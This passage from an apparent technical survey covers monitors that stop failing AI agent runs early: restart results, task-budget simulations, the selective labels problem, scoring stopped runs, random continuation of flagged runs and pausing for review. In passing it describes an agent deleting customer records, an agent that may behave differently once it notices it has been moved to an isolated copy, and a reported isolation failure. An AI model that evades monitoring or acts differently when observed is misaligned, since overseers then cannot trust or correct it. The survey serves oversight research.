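Restarting a run partway through can rescue a failing run or lose a good one, and how much it helps depends on what is kept from the first attempt. With the false alarm limit raised to 25%, FailFast stopped 194 of the 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, including about 80 that would have succeeded. Restarting those 194 tasks from scratch rescued about 23 runs that would have failed and lost about 22 that would have succeeded. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 66.8%, and token use rose by 18%.

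When the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old attempt's edits, it rescued about 33 runs and lost only 7. The success rate rose to 71.8%, and token use rose by 44%. The new attempt could ignore the edits, and it didn't see the old attempt's reasoning, which might have led it into the same mistake.

*Atropos* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) runs ten attempts at a task on a small model and predicts from all of them together whether the task will fail. If it predicts failure, it can hand the unfinished work to a stronger model instead of discarding it. Up to 27.57% of the predicted failures succeeded after the handoff. Combining ten attempts mostly shows whether the small model can handle the task, which the owner needs to know when choosing between models.

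### Spending the tokens on other tasks

An owner with many tasks can also save tokens by choosing which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts to compare this with stopping runs. A policy chose a task, drew one of that task's recorded attempts at random and subtracted the tokens the attempt had used from its budget. The score was the number of different tasks solved before the budget ran out.

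With 2 million tokens for 500 tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 on average when the tasks were taken in turn. It solved 162 when they were chosen by expected success per token, starting from another model's results. Knowing every task's true success rate would have raised that to about 173.

On 250 tasks attempted by Laguna-XS.2, a policy that relied on stopping flagged runs at turn 5 solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose its tasks well. With the monitor added, the better policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, though none of these differences was statistically clear. The simulation counted only the tokens that stopped runs had already used, so it wasn't biased against stopping.

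Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated monitors of different accuracy to find how accurate one must be for stopping runs to improve on a good choice of tasks. The within-task AUROC had to reach about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00.

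In the SWE-rebench collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget goes to tasks the agent usually solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

The required accuracy applies to someone with a long list of tasks and too few tokens for all of them, not to an owner with a single bug to fix, who has no other tasks to choose from. The simulation also gave its policies each task's average token use in advance, which a real owner would have to estimate.

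### Why the results differ

The favourable studies compare stopping runs early with letting every run finish, while the replay study compares it with a better use of the same tokens, so both results can be right. For example, FailFast can save 20% of the tokens on a fixed list of tasks even if choosing the tasks more carefully would have saved more.

A monitor that waits longer has more evidence but fewer steps left to save. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that FailFast waits until step 20 and learns from test results along the way, whereas the monitor in their replay decided at turn 5.

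The restart results suggest that FailFast's alarms mainly picked out hard tasks. About 41% of the 194 stopped runs would have succeeded if left alone, and when the agent restarted those tasks from scratch, about 42% of the new attempts succeeded. Restarting therefore hardly helped, as one would expect if the alarms carried little information about the particular attempt. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, restarting raised the overall success rate by 1.6 to 2.6 points, which fits the earlier finding that weaker agents' failures are easier to detect.

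A task's difficulty is no reason to restart a run, but it can still be a reason to stop one if each task gets only a single attempt.

The losses that Vasudev and colleagues found came instead from disturbing agents while they kept running, which some agents handled badly. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports that a method that sends corrective advice during the run raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. Such advice may interrupt a strong agent that was doing well.

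### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers could count the wrongly stopped runs in all these studies because they had recordings of complete runs or comparable runs without interventions. In actual use, operators can't tell from a stopped run whether the alarm was right.

Suppose a monitor stops 200 of 1,000 runs, and 600 of the other 800 succeed. If 50 of the stopped runs would have succeeded, the agent's true success rate is 65%. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives 60%, and leaving them out gives 75%.

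The gap also affects later training data. A developer who labels the stopped runs as failures trains the next monitor to treat the signs that triggered those alarms as always leading to failure, although a quarter of the runs would have recovered. Leaving the runs out removes most of the examples the next monitor could use to learn about those signs. Either way, the old monitor's mistakes can persist unnoticed.

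Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that it arises because the data for judging a new decision system come from the existing system that the new one is meant to improve. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of courts that want to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial, but can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released.

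The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file. If so, released defendants differ from detained ones with identical files, and one group's outcomes are a poor guide to the other's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which builds on 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, obtains exact estimates only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded information, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed.

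An automatic monitor can satisfy the first assumption, because a developer can record everything it reads. But a fixed threshold violates the second, because the monitor stops every run above it, leaving no finished runs of that kind to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem with human experts. They may all decide the clearest cases the same way, so the outcomes of those cases never enter the data.

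### Scoring forecasts for a stopped run

The Trajectory Proper Score compares each forecast in a run with the outcome, so a missing outcome leaves it undefined. Raghu and colleagues replace the missing score with its expected value. If q_Z is the true success probability at the step where the run stopped, each earlier forecast F gets the score

q_Z × S(F, 1) + (1 - q_Z) × S(F, 0)

The expected score is the average of the scores for a success and a failure, weighted by how likely each was. Suppose the true probability of success at the stop was 25%. With squared error, a forecast of 25% has an expected error of 0.1875 and a forecast of 0% has one of 0.25, so the truthful forecast does better.

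The method makes two assumptions. First, for a given task, the time a run is cut off must be unrelated to the time its outcome would have been settled. Second, once the prefix is known, also knowing that the run was cut off must not help predict the outcome. A fixed step limit can satisfy both assumptions.

A monitor breaks the first assumption because it stops a run when the run looks likely to fail. The second assumption may hold if the monitor's decision depends only on the recorded prefix, but it fails if a person stops the run for reasons that aren't in the record. The formula also requires q_Z, and a fixed threshold leaves no finished runs from which to estimate it.

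When q_Z is unknown, Raghu and colleagues set it to zero, which treats the stopped run as a failure. They warn that this rewards a different forecast, the chance that the run will succeed before anything cuts it off. In the example, a forecast of 0% would now have no error, while the truthful 25% would have an error of 0.0625. If the monitor's own alarms end the runs, setting q_Z to zero counts every alarm as correct.

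A test on WebShop by Raghu and colleagues shows how much can be missing even without a monitor. Of 500 runs, 192 ended because the agent produced output the system couldn't read. The researchers excluded these, since such errors are probably related to failure. Of the remaining 308 runs, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. The unfinished runs were three times as long on average, but the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. Including the unfinished runs as failures improved the average logarithmic score from -0.816 to -0.657, although the forecasts didn't change.

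For runs that a monitor stops, Raghu and colleagues recommend methods such as inverse probability weighting. This method weights each observed outcome by one divided by its chance of being observed, so an outcome with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. It can't work if the chance is zero.

### Letting a random tenth continue

A developer can give every flagged run a nonzero chance of continuing by picking some at random to finish. Suppose the monitor flags 200 runs and the system lets a random tenth of them finish. If 5 of those 20 succeed, the developer can estimate that 25% of all flagged runs, or about 50, would have succeeded if allowed to finish.

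This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 finished runs. The 95% interval is about 9% to 49%, or 17 to 98 of the 200 runs. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate would take about 290 continued runs, and therefore about 2,900 flagged runs.

If 600 unflagged runs also succeeded, the monitor flagged about 50 of 650 good runs, a false alarm rate of 7.7%, with a range of roughly 3% to 14%. If a success is worth $20 and the remaining steps cost $2, stopping saves money only when fewer than 10% of the flagged runs would succeed. The estimate of 25% suggests that this monitor stops runs too readily, although the interval around that estimate extends just below 10%. The experiment cost $40 and produced five successes worth $100.

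The choice has to be random and made at the first alarm. If a person picks the runs that look most promising, the sample will make the monitor look worse than it is. Once a run is chosen, the system should ignore later alarms and give the agent no warning, because Vasudev and colleagues show that a warning can change the outcome. When the developer trains the next monitor, each of the 20 finished runs counts as ten runs.

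The share of runs allowed to continue can vary with how promising they look. A developer could let half of the borderline runs continue and only one in twenty of the runs that look hopeless, then weight them by 2 and 20. This gives more information near the threshold, where a small change would alter the decision. But very small shares make the estimate erratic, since a single surprising success can count as dozens of successes.

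Letting some flagged runs continue at random is reasonable when the concern is wasted compute, because the worst result is a slightly larger bill. It is a bad way to check an alarm about harm. If a monitor signals that the billing agent may be about to delete customer records, letting the agent continue one time in ten means accepting some of the deletions the monitor was meant to prevent.

Instead of stopping a suspicious run, the developer could move it to an isolated copy of its environment, with fake records and a password that gives no real access. The agent may behave differently if it notices the change, and isolation can fail, as it did in OpenAI's July incident. Where a copy isn't practical, the developer can test the monitor on constructed cases with known outcomes, or experts can review the records of stopped runs. Experts can judge whether the evidence justified the alarm, but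 they can't know what the agent would have done next.

### Pausing for review

If a run is paused rather than ended and a reviewer finds that the alarm was wrong, the agent can continue from the same step and the owner loses only time. The restart experiment gives indirect evidence that keeping the work matters. When the new attempt could reuse the old edits, the share of wrongly stopped runs that were lost fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. There seem to be no direct comparisons of pausing and ending a run.

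Whether pausing a run for review is worth the cost depends on what the alarm is about. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 14 runs, of which 10 were failing. A reviewer who never made a mistake would save $2 on each of those 10, or $20 in total. Reviewing all 14 would save money only if each review cost less than $1.43, which buys very little of an engineer's time. If the goal is to save compute, letting an automatic rule decide or letting the run finish is usually cheaper.

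Now suppose the alarm is about harm, and one flagged run in 100 would cause $10,000 of damage. If reviewing flagged runs prevents that damage, each review saves $100 on average, so even a careful one costing $50 is worthwhile. Flagging too many runs would still cause the approval fatigue described earlier.

A pause works only if the run can wait. A coding agent can usually stop for an hour without harm, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. Other people may change the files during the pause, or a login may expire, so the agent would resume under different conditions. Pausing before a risky action avoids more of these problems than pausing in the middle of one.

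Review also leaves some outcomes unknown. A run that the reviewer approves will finish and show whether the approval was right, but a run that the reviewer ends will not. The reviewer may also know something that isn't in the record, for example that a colleague had asked for the deletion, and a later analysis then faces the same difficulty as with the judge. Asking reviewers to record their reasons, and their estimate of the chance of harm before they decide, would make some of that knowledge available.
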